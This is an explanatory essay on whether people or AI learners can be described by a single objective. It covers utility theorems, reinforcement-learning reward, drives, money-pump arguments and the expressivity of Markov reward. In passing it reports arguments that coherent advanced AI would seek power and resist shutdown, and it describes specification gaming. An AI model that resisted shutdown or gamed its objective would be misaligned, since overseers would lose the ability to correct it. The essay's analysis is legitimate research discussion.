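# Utility, Reward and Drives: Can a Human or Artificial Learner Be Described by a Single Objective?

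## Preferences, utility, reward, drives and policies: the terms and the question

Economists commonly describe a person as maximising utility, and engineers commonly train AI systems to maximise reward. Both are single numbers, where more is better. But people can be hungry, tired and lonely at the same time, and a trained network has learned many habits of response, so it is not obvious that either has a single objective. Economics, psychology, neuroscience and machine learning have each studied whether a single objective can describe a learner, and each uses its own terms, several of which look interchangeable but differ in meaning.

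### Preference and utility

A preference relation ranks options. Given two options, a person may prefer one, value them equally, or have no ranking of them. Economists usually assume that the last case does not arise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* gives an example where that assumption looks doubtful: someone may be unable to say whether they would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct.

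A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. An option with several possible outcomes is ranked by its expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Amsterdam is assigned 0 and Cardiff 1. If the traveller is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok must get 0.75. A scale with Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 would put Bangkok at 4 and describe the same traveller equally well. The numbers represent the relative strength of one person's preferences, not amounts of pleasure, and using them to compare two people requires further assumptions.

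Earlier economists used "utility" to mean pleasure. They thought that the pursuit of pleasure drove choice, and they derived preference from pleasure. Around 1909 Vilfredo Pareto objected that no one could measure pleasure accurately, and economists came to treat preference as basic and utility as derived. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later proved that any preferences meeting certain conditions can be described as maximising expected utility.

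That leaves open what a preference is. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that explains choices. The difference matters in the panda case. On Samuelson's definition, someone who has to pick prefers whatever they pick, but on the other definition they may have picked only because they had to.

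### Reward and the learning loop

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system by trial and error. The learner repeatedly observes a situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward, which a learning rule uses to adjust the learner's future actions. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, gives the example of an untrained thermostat. At first it switches the heater on and off at random, and the room temperature swings wildly. Over many episodes, heating the room when it is cold and not when it is warm brings more reward, and the thermostat settles on turning the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise.

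A policy is the rule that maps a learner's situations to actions, or to probabilities of actions. In a modern system it is usually a neural network. The *Introduction* to Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls the policy the core of the learner because it alone is enough to determine behaviour. The book describes reward as the main basis for changing the policy. In the standard set-up, the policy does not take the reward as an input.

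Designers usually care about reward over a stretch of time, and the return is the quantity that adds it up. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, defines it as

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks later rewards.

Suppose a robot stands at a fork. Going left brings a reward of 1 at once and ends the episode. Going right brings 0 now, 0 at the next step and 3 at the step after that. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the return is 1 for going left and 0.9² × 3 = 2.43 for going right. So the move with the lower immediate reward has more than twice the return. Barto notes more generally, in the handbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning*, that pursuing immediate reward can cut off access to later reward and lower the total.

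A value function is the learner's estimate of the return to expect from a given situation. One step down the right-hand path, the robot's next reward is 0, but the correct value is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 because the reward of 3 comes one step later. At the fork, the correct value depends on the robot's policy: 2.43 if it always goes right, 1 if it always goes left, and about 1.7 if it tosses a fair coin. A robot that has never gone right has no experience from which to estimate the value of the right-hand path, and a bad estimate could keep it going left indefinitely.

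The policy is "at the fork, go right". If an engineer freezes the policy after training and switches the reward off, the robot still goes right.

The discount factor is also part of the objective, so a designer who sets the rewards carefully but leaves the discount at the software's default has still influenced which way the robot turns. At 0.5 per step, the right-hand path has a return of only 0.75, and a robot that maximises return should go left. Murphy points out that a discount factor amounts to an assumption about how long the interaction will last. A factor of 0.9 corresponds to a one-in-ten chance that the interaction will end at each step.

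Language models fit this picture loosely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Lambert describes the usual set-up, the situation is a prompt, the action is a whole response, and the response receives a single reward. There are no later steps to discount, so the reward equals the return. The reward comes from another network trained to predict what people prefer. Engineers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from where it started, so training does not maximise that reward alone. Developers also use many stages of training, and some now train specialist models separately and then merge their skills into one model. Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in 2026, draws on nine such specialists. It is hard to say what single objective a system like that had even during training, and what objective the finished model has is a further question.

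### Drives

A drive is a motivational state that depends on the condition of the body, such as thirst. Psychologists agree on little beyond that. *Humans have a basic physical and psychological need to move the body*, a review that proposes that physical activity is a drive, lists definitions ranging from a motivation that arises from a need to a general state of readiness for action.

For most of the twentieth century, the dominant view was that a drive is an unpleasant state that pushes an animal to act, and that the reward is relief. Kent Berridge's *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) describes this view, and Clark Hull's drive reduction theory is its best-known version. The theory explains much ordinary human behaviour poorly. *Motivation States for Physical Activity and Sedentary Behavior* gives the example of people who climb mountains, which satisfies no simple bodily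 need.

A more recent approach connects drives to reinforcement learning. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define primary rewards as outcomes that meet bodily needs, and prove that within their model seeking reward is equivalent to keeping the body stable. *Heterogeneous appetite patterns in depression*, a 2024 modelling study, defines the drive as the distance between the body's present and ideal states, and the reward as the reduction in that distance from one step to the next.

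Suppose water is the only variable and distance is a simple difference. If an animal that is 4 units short drinks 3 units, its drive falls from 4 to 1, so the reward is 3. If it then drinks another 3 units, it overshoots by 2, so its drive rises from 1 to 2 and the reward is −1. The same amount of water gives a different reward because the drive was different before each drink, which is one good reason not to use "drive" and "reward" for the same thing.

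When an animal has several needs at once, the model adds the deviations in water, sodium and so on into one distance. Its adjustable constants determine how much one large deficit counts relative to several small ones. The competing drives become a single number because the modeller wrote a formula that combines them. Experiments would have to test whether an animal's brain computes any such sum. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) mentions a proposal that instead treats hunger and thirst as basic pursuits in their own right.

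### Where each item sits

| Item | Where it sits | When it matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preference relation | In a chooser's judgements, or in the pattern of their choices | Whenever there are options to compare |
| Utility function | In an observer's description, unless the chooser actually computes with it | When someone predicts, explains or plans choices |
| Reward | In the training set-up, or in a theorist's model of an animal | After an action, as input to the learning rule |
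| Return | In the arithmetic over a run of rewards | When someone scores a whole course of behaviour |
| Value function | Inside the learner, if it has one | During learning, and sometimes during choice |
| Policy | Inside the learner | At every action |
| Drive | In a body | All the time, rising and falling with the body's needs |

People conflate utility and reward more often than any other pair of these terms, and understandably. Murphy observes that choosing a policy to maximise expected total reward is a case of maximising expected utility. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), a widely read essay on AI alignment, appears to deny this. Turner argues that utility functions express how good outcomes are, whereas reward is a mechanism that shapes the learner's cognition, and that it is a mistake to think of reward as a kind of utility function.

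Murphy and Turner disagree less than they seem to. Murphy is defining a problem in which the return serves as a utility function over whole courses of events, with each reward as one term in the sum. Turner is describing the network that training produces, which need not contain a statement of the problem it was trained to solve. In their *Introduction*, Sutton and Barto note that "reinforcement learning" names both a problem and the methods for solving it, and they attribute many confusions to the failure to keep the two apart. When they call maximising total reward the agent's "sole objective" in the same chapter, they are stating the problem.

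### Three claims

Someone who says that a system "has a single objective" could mean any of the following:

- Its behaviour fits one. Some utility function exists such that the system's choices are the ones that would maximise it. (The behaviour claim.)
- It contains one. Something inside the system represents an objective, and the system selects its actions by reference to it. (The mechanism claim.)
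- A designer can state one. Everything that someone wants from the system can go into a single quantity to maximise. (The design claim.)

The behaviour claim is true of an ordinary thermostat with the 70°F rule, because it acts just as a device minimising the gap between the room's temperature and 70°F would. The mechanism claim is hard to justify, because the rule compares a reading with a threshold and never ranks outcomes. As for the design claim, the householder probably wants warmth, low bills and no heating while the family is away, and keeping the room close to 70°F achieves only some of that.

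Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. Two robots at the fork can both go right for different reasons. One has a table with the entry "fork: right". The other calculates the values of the two paths, compares 1 for left with 2.43 for right, and goes right. Both have policies by *Introduction*'s definition, which allows anything from a lookup table to an extensive search, and we can't tell them apart by watching them at this fork. If the 3 at the end of the right-hand path drops to 1 and both robots are told, the one that calculates compares 0.81 with 1 and goes left. The one with the table keeps going right until more training changes its entry.

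Even if an agent does weigh outcomes internally, its choices may not reveal how it does so. In a draft titled *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, the philosopher Edward Elliott takes an agent whose preferences maximise expected utility and constructs five other models that yield the same preferences. One of them changes the probabilities and adjusts the utilities to compensate. For example, someone who always carries an umbrella might think rain has an even chance, or might give it one chance in four but care twice as much about what happens in the rain and two-thirds as much about what happens when it is dry. Every product of probability and utility stays the same, so every choice does too. Philosophers who think that beliefs are real states that help to cause preferences will say these are two different minds, while those who treat the probabilities as a summary of the preferences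 will say there is no difference between them.

The inference also fails in the other direction, because a system could contain an objective and still act in ways that no single utility function over destinations would fit. For example, a driver who moved house last week may intend to go to the new home but turn towards the old address out of habit. Abel and Ho distinguish goals from habits, which may not be rational, and from desires, which may never affect behaviour.

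The design claim is further removed still, because it concerns whether a number can capture what a person wants. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, use the title phrase for behaviour that meets the letter of an objective but misses the intended outcome. Their examples include the myth of King Midas and a student who is rewarded for good homework and copies someone else's. The student may well be pursuing a single objective with complete consistency, even though the teacher has failed to state what they wanted. Conversely, a designer might specify a flawless reward, but training might produce a policy that responds to something else that happened to coincide with it.

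Abel and Ho treat reward as notation. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself and gets its meaning only from the preference over policies that the whole reward function picks out. Which preferences the notation can express is then a mathematical question, and so is whether reward can capture every goal, as the reward hypothesis holds. A proof either way would show what a designer can write down as a reward, but not what a particular trained network has inside it.

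### Why the answer matters

Predictions about powerful AI often assume that it maximises a utility function. One familiar argument is that an agent maximising almost any utility function would try to acquire resources, since resources help with almost any aim. Such predictions concern situations that nobody has observed yet, where a utility function fitted to past choices is a weak guide, as the two robots show. The mechanism claim would support these predictions much better. If advanced systems do contain one objective and choose by it, a very capable system could competently pursue any mistake in how that objective was stated. If they are closer to a bundle of learned responses, or to several goals that prevail in different circumstances, they could still do great harm, but the argument for expecting that harm would need other premises. Looking for a single objective inside them might also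 be the wrong way to make them safe.

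## Theorems on when preferences amount to a utility function

In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved which preferences fit a utility function when the options involve risk. Their result is a representation theorem, a proof that each set of preferences that obeys stated axioms has a function that describes it. The options are lotteries, which give one or more outcomes with known probabilities. A guaranteed outcome counts as a lottery with one possible result.

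### Four axioms and one measurement

Write X ≽ Y for "the agent likes X at least as much as Y". If X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not, the agent strictly prefers X, written X ≻ Y. If both hold, the agent is indifferent. The expression pX + (1 − p)Z stands for a lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. The philosopher Elliott Thornley gives the four axioms in this form in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023):

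| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | The agent can compare any two lotteries | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X |
| Transitivity | Rankings carry over from one comparison to the next | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z |
| Independence | Mixing the same third lottery into two options, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged | If X ≻ Y and 0 < p < 1, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z |
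| Continuity | Nothing is so good or so bad that every chance of it, however small, outweighs all else | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z for some p and q strictly between 0 and 1 |

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, with a number for each outcome, such that

X ≽ Y exactly when E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)]

where E[u(X)] is the expected utility of X. Rewards that add up over time need a fifth axiom as well.

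Suppose someone prefers chocolate to a banana and a banana to an apple. We can set the apple's utility to 0 and the chocolate's to 1. The axioms imply that there is some gamble between chocolate and an apple that this person likes exactly as much as a banana. If that gamble gives a 60% chance of chocolate and a 40% chance of an apple, the banana's utility is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

That one measurement is enough to compare any two of the infinitely many lotteries over these three treats. Suppose one lottery gives equal chances of a banana and an apple, and another gives a 25% chance of chocolate and a 75% chance of an apple. The banana is worth a 60% chance of chocolate, so the first lottery is worth a 30% chance, and the person should choose it over the second. If they choose the second, their preferences violate at least one of the axioms. With ten outcomes instead of three, eight measurements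 would be enough.

The function is unique apart from its scale and zero point, which are arbitrary, as they were for the traveller choosing between Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam. Other changes to the numbers misrepresent the person's preferences between gambles, even if they keep the treats in the same order. Squaring the numbers, for example, gives 0, 0.36 and 1. The 60% gamble would then have an expected utility of 0.6 and the banana a utility of 0.36, although the person is indifferent between them.

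Reasonable people can break these axioms. Someone who would refuse even the smallest risk of death to gain a penny violates continuity. A parent with one sweet and two children may care about both children equally but prefer tossing a coin to giving the sweet directly to either one. No utility function over who gets the sweet fits that preference, because a toss can't have a higher expected utility than both of its results. If the other axioms hold, independence must fail. But the parent could reply that "Ann gets it after a fair toss" and "Ann gets it because I picked her" are different outcomes, and if outcomes are described that way, a utility function fits again.

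### The argument from exploitation

The theorem does not guarantee that any real agent satisfies the axioms. In 2007 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that we should expect advanced AI systems to satisfy them, because an agent that violates them is vulnerable to losing resources without getting anything in return. Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the idea in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) using dominated strategies, which do worse than some alternative in at least one way the agent cares about without doing better in any other.

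In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, which leaves her 3 apples worse off than when she started. No fixed exchange rate between apples and oranges is consistent with all her trades.

Another example is a hospital administrator called Robert, who wants only to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. If Robert buys a $1,000,000 liver transplant that saves one life and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that saves three, he could save more lives by moving the money. Setting aside options too large for the budget, if he wastes nothing, he must act as if he puts a consistent price on a life. Yudkowsky notes that Robert may never have thought of a price. Suppose he accepts everything below $500,000 per life,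 rejects everything above $600,000, and has no options in between. His choices then fit a price of $510,000 and a price of $590,000 equally well. So even if this argument succeeds, it supports a claim about Robert's behaviour and not about a mechanism in his head.

The general argument's premises are that an agent that no utility function fits is liable to follow dominated strategies, and that a sufficiently advanced AI system would not follow them. The conclusion is that such systems will behave as if maximising expected utility (Bales, *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*). Arguments about AI risk often add that such agents would seek power and resist shutdown.

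### A money pump

The link between breaking the axioms and losing out is easiest to see with cyclic preferences. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes a coffee drinker who likes sweetness but prefers less sugar when they can't taste the difference. They can't tell one lump from two, or two from three, so they prefer one lump to two and two to three, but they prefer three lumps to one because three tastes sweeter.

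If this person has a cup with one lump, they will swap it for a cup with three lumps, then swap three for two, and then pay a penny to swap two for one. They have the original cup back but have lost a penny, and the exploiter can repeat the trades.

A drinker who knows all the offers in advance can avoid losing money. They can predict that if they accept the two-lump cup, they will pay a penny at the last step and end up with one lump. They prefer three lumps to that, so they stop after the first swap.

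Gustafsson replies with a different sequence, which catches people who plan ahead. The drinker again holds one lump and knows every offer to come. The exploiter asks for a penny to go away. If the drinker refuses, the exploiter will offer two lumps in exchange for the cup, and if the drinker refuses that too, three lumps. The drinker reasons backwards:

- At the last offer, they would take three lumps over one.
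- So refusing the two-lump cup means getting three lumps. They prefer two, so they would take the two-lump cup.
- So refusing to pay means getting two lumps. They would rather have one lump and be a penny poorer, so they pay.

If the drinker had refused all three offers, they would have the same cup and still have the penny. Each choice is sensible given the preferences, so Gustafsson concludes that the preferences are at fault. This seems right if the drinker cares only about the coffee and the money. Experiments are needed to find out whether real people and animals have circular preferences.

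### Agents that cannot rank everything

Circular preferences are only one way to violate the axioms. The argument for expected utility has to rule out the others too, and Thornley argues that no theorem does this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't involve exploiters or losses, and neither does a later one by Leonard Savage that derives the agent's probabilities as well as the utilities. "Dutch book" arguments do involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but its proof assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Some readers objected that Thornley's definition of "coherence theorem" was too narrow. Thornley answered that a looser definition would not make the argument work, because it needs theorems that meet the stronger one.

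The remaining arguments are money pumps, and they depend mainly on completeness. Gustafsson's money pump for transitivity assumes completeness, as do the arguments for independence and continuity. All three would therefore fail to apply to an agent with incomplete preferences unless there is a separate money pump for completeness.

Incompleteness is easy to mistake for indifference. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will choose either, but if one pot gains a dollar, they will choose that one. A person might also have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, but adding a dollar to the egg might not make them prefer it. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. Having to choose doesn't remove the gap, since people can pick arbitrarily between options they can't compare.

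The obvious money pump uses two trades between options the agent can't rank. Call the egg A, the egg plus a dollar A+, and the album B. The agent prefers A+ to A but can't rank B against either. It starts with A+ and may trade it for B, since it doesn't prefer A+ to B. It may then trade B for A for the same reason. It has then lost a dollar, though neither trade went against its preferences.

But the agent doesn't have to make both trades. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is strictly worse than one already turned down. The agent turned down A+ when it took the album, and the plain egg, A, is worse than A+, so the agent keeps the album. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it has no preference between the album and the plain egg.

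In other cases, the policy does not force an agent that plans ahead to act against a strict preference. Suppose the agent turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The policy forbids Z because Z is worse than X, so the agent must take Y. This is a problem only if the agent strictly prefers Z to Y. But then, by transitivity, Y is also worse than X, and an agent that foresaw this choice would have kept X. Thornley's proof therefore assumes that strict preferences are transitive, that the agent knows which offers are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices.

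Gustafsson had already objected to this kind of reasoning on the grounds that a rational agent should compare only the options still available. Once the agent holds the album, the egg with the dollar is a sunk cost, so on this view taking the plain egg is not irrational. Gustafsson locates the mistake one step earlier, in giving up the egg with the dollar, and from there builds a stronger money pump in which an agent's preferential gaps force it to lose.

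The sunk-cost objection may be a good argument about rationality, but the prediction about AI systems requires that advanced systems will in fact ignore the offers they have turned down. Thornley points out that they would have good reason not to. Even if the objection is right, a designer could still build an agent that keeps a record of refused offers, or training could produce one.

An advantage of completeness is that an agent with complete and transitive preferences needs no record of its past trades, because every trade it accepts leaves it with something at least as good as before. An agent with gaps in its preferences needs that record to avoid trading its way to a worse option, though keeping one is probably a small burden for a capable system. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training such gaps into AI systems so that they don't resist shutdown.

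### Would such an agent fill the gaps?

Without completeness, a set of utility functions replaces the single one. The agent prefers one option to another only when every function in the set agrees. In *The shape of incomplete preferences*, Nau drops completeness from a closely related set of axioms and proves a result of this kind. For the egg and the album, two functions are enough. One gives A, A+ and B the values 1, 1.1 and 2, and the other gives them 1, 1.1 and 0. Both rank A+ above A, but one ranks B above them and the other ranks it below. A set of utility functions is a natural way to model an agent with several objectives and no exchange rate between them.

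An agent like this could refuse any trade that isn't a strict improvement, a rule Thornley attributes to John Wentworth. The rule protects A+ from the pump but can make the agent miss a gain. Suppose the agent holds the plain egg and can trade it for the album, then trade the album for the egg with a dollar. It refuses the first trade because the album isn't a strict improvement on the egg, so it never gets the dollar.

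Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* contains a rule that avoids both problems. The agent compares whole plans, discards any plan worse than another available one, and picks freely among the rest. It doesn't later switch to a plan it would have discarded earlier. In this example, the agent starts by discarding the plan to keep the plain egg, because trading twice is better. Petersen proves that agents following the rule avoid dominated strategies, including when outcomes are uncertain.

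Wentworth and David Lorell have argued that gaps in preferences are still a handicap, and an agent can sometimes gain by narrowing them. For example, an agent might want more forests and more libraries but be unable to compare the two. Tomorrow a coin toss will determine which of two deals it is offered. One adds ten forests and removes a library, and the other adds ten libraries and removes a forest. If the agent refuses any deal that would take away a forest or a library, it gains nothing. If it commits today to accepting whichever deal comes, it gains an average of 4.5 forests and 4.5 libraries (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 of each).

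Once committed, the agent acts as if a forest were worth somewhere between a tenth of a library and ten libraries, so it still has no settled view on swapping one forest for two libraries. But if it expected a wider variety of deals, the range would narrow, perhaps almost to a single exchange rate, and the agent would be very hard to distinguish from one with a single utility function.

Petersen answers this worry by arguing that the agent's preferences haven't changed. A mule that can't compare hay with water may set off towards the hay. An observer can now predict where it will end up, but the mule picked its direction arbitrarily and could equally have gone the other way. Petersen also proves that, under certain assumptions, some choices stay arbitrary however many decisions the agent faces. A commenter on the essay objects that after picking a plan, the agent behaves as though its preferences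 were complete, and that its behaviour is what matters if people want to be able to switch the agent off.

The comment seems right about predicting behaviour after the plan is in place. But the single objective that fits the agent would then depend partly on which plan it happened to pick. Two agents that were identical at the start could pick different plans and end up with different apparent utility functions.

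### Any behaviour maximises something

All these arguments take the agent's preferences as given. If someone has only the agent's behaviour to go on, finding a utility function that fits is far too easy. The AI researcher Rohin Shah shows how in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. Take any policy whatsoever and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

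The policy scores 1 at every step, and any other policy scores less. Daniel Dewey had earlier used this kind of construction for "observation-utility maximisers" (O-maximisers), whose utility functions score whole histories of actions and observations.

Shah's example is a robot that constantly twitches. Over 100 steps it scores 100, the highest possible score, on a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches. The coffee drinker who keeps paying to go round in a circle also maximises a function that rewards exactly those choices. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates that history highest.

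This is compatible with Thornley's argument that no utility function represents an agent with gaps in its preferences, because he means a function that captures all of the agent's preferences, including its inability to rank the egg and the album. Shah is concerned with whether a function can fit what the agent does, which is possible once the agent has picked up the album.

For AI, this means that the claim "advanced systems will look like utility maximisers" predicts nothing by itself. It doesn't predict that they will seek resources, since the twitching robot doesn't. Shah agrees that nobody would build a very intelligent machine to twitch, but that is a fact about builders and doesn't follow from any theorem about preferences. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) broadly agrees with Shah but treats the issue as more complicated. Grace (2021), in *Coherence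 arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagrees more sharply and argues that coherence still pushes agents towards pursuing goals. That is plausible for an agent that already cares about outcomes and can notice when its own aims conflict, but the twitching robot has no such aims.

So the claim needs limits on which utility functions count, and there are several candidates.

One restriction is to let utility depend only on the final state of the world. The coffee drinker's circle of trades ends with the same cup and one penny less, so no utility function that assigns a higher value to having the penny fits that behaviour. A function that gives every state the same value still fits any behaviour, including the twitching robot's, so the restriction rules something out only if the agent has some strict preferences that an observer can establish separately. The restriction also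 excludes too much. The parent who wanted a fair toss cares about how Ann got the sweet, and Shah notes more generally that functions over states leave out things people care about.

Gustafsson restricts which outcomes count as different, allowing a distinction between two outcomes only if rationality does not require indifference between them. Getting something through a fair toss might therefore count as different from getting it without one. In Gustafsson's view, "one lump, when I could have kept my penny" does not count as a separate outcome, so the coffee drinker can't use that description to excuse their preferences. This handles both cases well, but it depends on a judgement about what it is rational to care about. Such a judgement can be part of a theory of rationality, but someone predicting what an unfamiliar machine will do has no guarantee that the machine draws the same distinctions.

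One limit is to require the function to be simple. The function that rewards each twitch is as long as a full list of the robot's actions, so it is no easier to use than the list and adds no information. By contrast, the function for the three treats determines infinitely many choices from one measured number. Shah expects that an agent with an explicitly represented utility function would usually be goal-directed, because anything represented explicitly has to be fairly simple. However, this limit depends on what is inside the agent as well as on how well the function fits its behaviour.

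Training may supply some of these limits in practice. If developers grade a system on results, such as whether a program runs or a delivery arrives, going in circles wastes effort and tends to score badly. Preferences for particular sequences of actions, regardless of outcome, would be unlikely to develop unless those sequences happened to produce good results. A utility function over outcomes is therefore more likely to describe the trained system reasonably well, at least in situations like those it trained on. This argument depends on how developers train the system, so it would be weaker for one graded on its manner, honesty or adherence to rules.

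## Theorems on what a reward signal can express

Anyone who trains a system by reinforcement learning has to state the goal as a reward, one number per step. In 2004 Richard Sutton, co-author of the field's standard textbook, proposed the reward hypothesis, which is the most general form of the design claim. The hypothesis, as quoted in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022), is that all goals and purposes "can be well thought of as maximization" of the expected sum of the rewards the learner receives.

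In *Reward is enough* (2021), Sutton, David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup later proposed something stronger, that intelligence itself, including perception, language and social skills, can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues quote one of the earlier paper's examples, an agent that receives 1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, the agent might have to learn how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help and set up a company.

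The reward hypothesis is about which goals a designer can express as a reward, while *Reward is enough* predicts what an agent would become by maximising reward. Bowling and colleagues connect the two using the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If that definition is right and every goal can be expressed as a reward, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

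TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the stronger claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless", because its main support is that intelligent behaviour is consistent with maximising some reward. The twitching robot's behaviour was also consistent with maximising a utility function. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, traces the idea to the self-interested "Homo economicus" of economics and to radical behaviourism, though an idea with those origins could still be true. The reward hypothesis is easier to test, because "goal" and "reward" can both be defined exactly.

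### Always going the same way

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learner, Bob, who maximises whatever reward she gives him. Bob's world has a finite number of states. Alice has to use a Markov reward function, which can depend on Bob's latest step but not on earlier ones.

One way to define a task is to sort policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A reward function expresses the task if all the acceptable policies earn the same return from the starting state and every other policy earns less. Abel and colleagues proved that for some of these tasks no Markov reward function exists. They proved the same for some tasks defined by ranking policies or courses of events.

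One of their examples is a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever that is. The difficulty is easier to see in a circular corridor with four doors, where the robot's state is the door it is at. The robot may go clockwise for ever or anticlockwise for ever, but it may not change direction.

Suppose some reward makes both acceptable policies optimal. The clockwise robot passes every door, so clockwise must be a best move at every door; otherwise the robot could get a higher return by doing something else there. By the same argument, anticlockwise is also a best move at every door. A robot that makes a best move at every step gets the highest possible return, so any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes every mixture of them optimal, including shuttling between two doors.

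Alice could easily ask for clockwise movement only, by giving a reward of 1 for each clockwise move, but she can't express that either direction is acceptable as long as the robot keeps going the same way.

Letting the acceptable policies earn different returns sometimes helps, provided they all earn more than the rest. Suppose a courier turns left or right at each of two junctions, and Alice objects only to two right turns. If she pays 1 for each left turn, the acceptable policies earn 2, 1 and 1, and the unacceptable one earns 0. But if she wants one left turn and one right turn, in either order, no payments work. Left-right and right-left together collect the same four payments as left-left and right-right together, so at least one unacceptable policy must earn at least as much as one of the acceptable ones.

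Abel and colleagues also found an efficient algorithm that, given a task and a full description of the environment, either produces a suitable reward function or determines that none exists. They ran it on batches of 200 random tasks, usually in environments with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the settings they tried, some tasks had no suitable reward function, and such tasks became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. Real tasks are not random, so it is hard to say how often designers would encounter one with no suitable reward function.

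Another of their theorems, more worrying for designers, is that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward function works in all of them. So Alice may have to know where Bob will be working before she can write his reward.

### Adding memory, and what it costs

The corridor task becomes expressible if the state includes the robot's last move. Alice can then give a reward of 1 for repeating the last move and 0 for reversing it. A robot that always goes clockwise or always goes anticlockwise earns 1 at every step after the first, while a robot that reverses earns 0 for that step.

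This repair only increases the corridor's states from four to nine, one for each combination of four doors and two possible last moves, plus the start, when there is no last move. Other goals need much more memory. If a cleaning robot's reward depends on which of ten rooms it has already cleaned, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible records, and the robot could be in any of the ten rooms, which makes 10,240 states. If the reward depends on the whole history, a robot with two moves per step has more than a million possible histories after 20 steps. It would almost never meet the same one twice, so it would have little chance to learn from experience.

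A reward machine records only the part of the history that affects the reward. It consists of a small set of memory states, with rules for moving between them and for giving rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes one for a mining task where the agent must find equipment, then gold or platinum, and then reach a market. The machine gives a reward of 1 for delivering gold, 1.1 for delivering platinum, and nothing if the agent does these steps out of order. It needs only five memory states: nothing found, equipment found, gold found, platinum found, and finished. When the memory state is added to the agent's own state, the reward is Markov again, so standard learning algorithms work.

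Reward machines can handle sequences, loops and conditions, but *Reward Machines* (2020) notes that more complex patterns would require an external memory. For example, a machine with finitely many states can't check that a robot has returned exactly as many crates as it took if the number has no upper limit.

When a reward depends on past events, someone also has to know which events the learner must remember. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a robot that is rewarded for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and hasn't yet received it. If the robot's state doesn't record past requests, the same delivery is sometimes rewarded and sometimes not, for no reason the robot can detect. Designers usually add the missing memory in advance, using complete knowledge of the environment and the reward. The paper describes algorithms that instead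 learn from experience what to remember.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* also suggests using Abel and colleagues' algorithm to detect when a description of the state leaves out something the task needs. On this view, the problem in the corridor task lies in the robot's description of its world, which ignored its last move, rather than in reward itself. That seems fair, but the reward hypothesis then depends on the designer's ability to find a good enough description.

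### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues asked exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They define a goal as a preference relation over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and lotteries between histories. If the preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, every history can be assigned a utility u. The reward for each step can then be defined as the change in u at that step. But this reward may depend on the entire history, which is the demanding case described above.

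For a Markov reward, the preferences must also satisfy a fifth axiom, called temporal γ-indifference. Under this axiom, adding the same step t to the beginning of two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t. The added step may therefore weaken or remove the preference, but it can't reverse it.

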